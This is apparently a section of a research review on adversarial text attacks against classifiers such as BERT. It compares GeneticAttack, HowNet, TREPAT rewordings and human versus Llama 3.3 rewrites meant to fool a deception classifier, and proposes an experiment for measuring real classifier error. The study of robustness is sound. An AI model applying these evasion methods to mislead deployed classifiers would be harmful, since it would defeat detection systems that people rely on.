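Loosening GeneticAttack's limits produced the familiar trade-off, raising its success rate but lowering the share of texts that kept their label. With 200 texts, the six-point fall in that share for the BiLSTM could be chance, but the 18-point fall for BERT could not. The HowNet attack did better than the loosened GeneticAttack on both measures against the same classifiers, so much of the trade-off came from GeneticAttack rather than from the classifiers. Roughly two thirds of the reviews had an edit that changed the prediction and kept the label, but GeneticAttack had found one for only about half.

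This holds for labels but not for meaning. HowNet's substitutes for "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish" include "cheese" and "popcorn", which keep the sentiment but change the kind of dish. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which lists this attack as PSO, readers rated it only 1.99 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

In their 2024 test of language-model rewordings, Przybyła and colleagues varied the generator in another way. One version of their TREPAT attack used each rewording whole, and the other used only parts of it. These are the results with BERT as the target and at most 50 queries per text. The semantic score is the average BLEURT value of the successful edits.

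| Task | Predictions changed, whole rewordings | Semantic score | Predictions changed, parts | Semantic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propaganda | 56.3% | 0.54 | 38.7% | 0.71 |
| Fact checking | 64.4% | 0.73 | 44.4% | 0.82 |
| Rumours | 17.1% | 0.69 | 14.2% | 0.87 |
| News | 30.0% | 0.90 | 18.5% | 0.94 |

Whole rewordings changed more predictions than partial ones and kept less of the meaning in all four tasks. Since the classifier was the same in each row, the difference comes from how much of the rewording the generator used.

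The results on the news articles also show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Two older attacks, BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack, changed no predictions within 50 queries, but whole rewordings fooled the same classifier on 30% of the articles, with a high average semantic score. The query limit also matters, because BeamAttack gained an advantage over TREPAT once each attack could make 250 queries.

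Some of the lost meaning came from the text generator rather than the classifier. Przybyła and colleagues noticed that language models often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that differed too much from the original. The attack discarded most of these replacements, which left it with fewer usable edits on the subjects where misinformation is common.

### People against a language model

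The widest gap between two generators comes from the October 2026 study by Pfründer and colleagues, in which people and Llama 3.3 rewrote personal stories to mislead a lie-detecting classifier. Both received the same instructions, had up to ten attempts per story, and saw the classifier's prediction after each one. Llama 3.3 was a stronger attacker than the other two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.

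| Task | Success, people | Success, Llama 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |

The classifier often mistook true stories for invented ones when people rewrote them, but almost never when Llama did, so a test with Llama alone would have missed this weakness. A test with people alone would have missed many of the weaknesses that Llama found.

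Even if all 70 low-rated human rewrites that the researchers dropped counted as failures, people would still have succeeded in about 40% of their attempts overall, so the exclusions can't explain the gap on true stories. Pfründer and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Mozes and colleagues, which compared people and programs at swapping words to fool a sentiment classifier. Requiring the edits to preserve meaning and grammar sharply reduced the share of the programs' edits that were valid, while people's edits remained valid more often, so part of the reduction there also came from the generator.

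### An experiment that would separate the two causes

Each edit that changes the prediction and that readers accept as faithful is a real error by the classifier. A measured curve of success against strictness can therefore reveal a weakness, but it can't rule one out, because a better generator may succeed where this one failed. This makes the curve's height a lower limit on e. Running several generators on the same texts and pooling their successes raises that limit, and a proof like the one by Huang and colleagues can give an upper limit. If attacks succeed on 20% of the texts and a proof rules out harmful edits for 50%, e is between 20% and 50%.

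The slope of the curve is ambiguous too. In this invented example, a stricter requirement cuts success from 40% to 10% for two different reasons:

| | e, loose | h, loose | Success, loose | e, strict | h, strict | Success, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few suitable texts remain | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| The generator stops finding them | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

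To distinguish the two sources, a researcher could take short texts and a fixed list of allowed edits, such as all combinations of up to three synonym swaps, and run the classifier on every version. Readers would then rate how well each version that changed the prediction kept the original meaning. This gives e at every level of strictness. Running the generator on the same texts, limited to the same edits, gives h. Repeating the test with a second generator and a second classifier would show whether the result depends on one pairing.

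Readers would need to rate only the edits that change the classifier's prediction. In the synonym test by Huang and colleagues, 82% of the sentences that the normally trained classifier got right had no such edit, so readers would need to look only at the other 18%. The result would hold only for the listed edits, so a classifier that passed could still fail on a free paraphrase.
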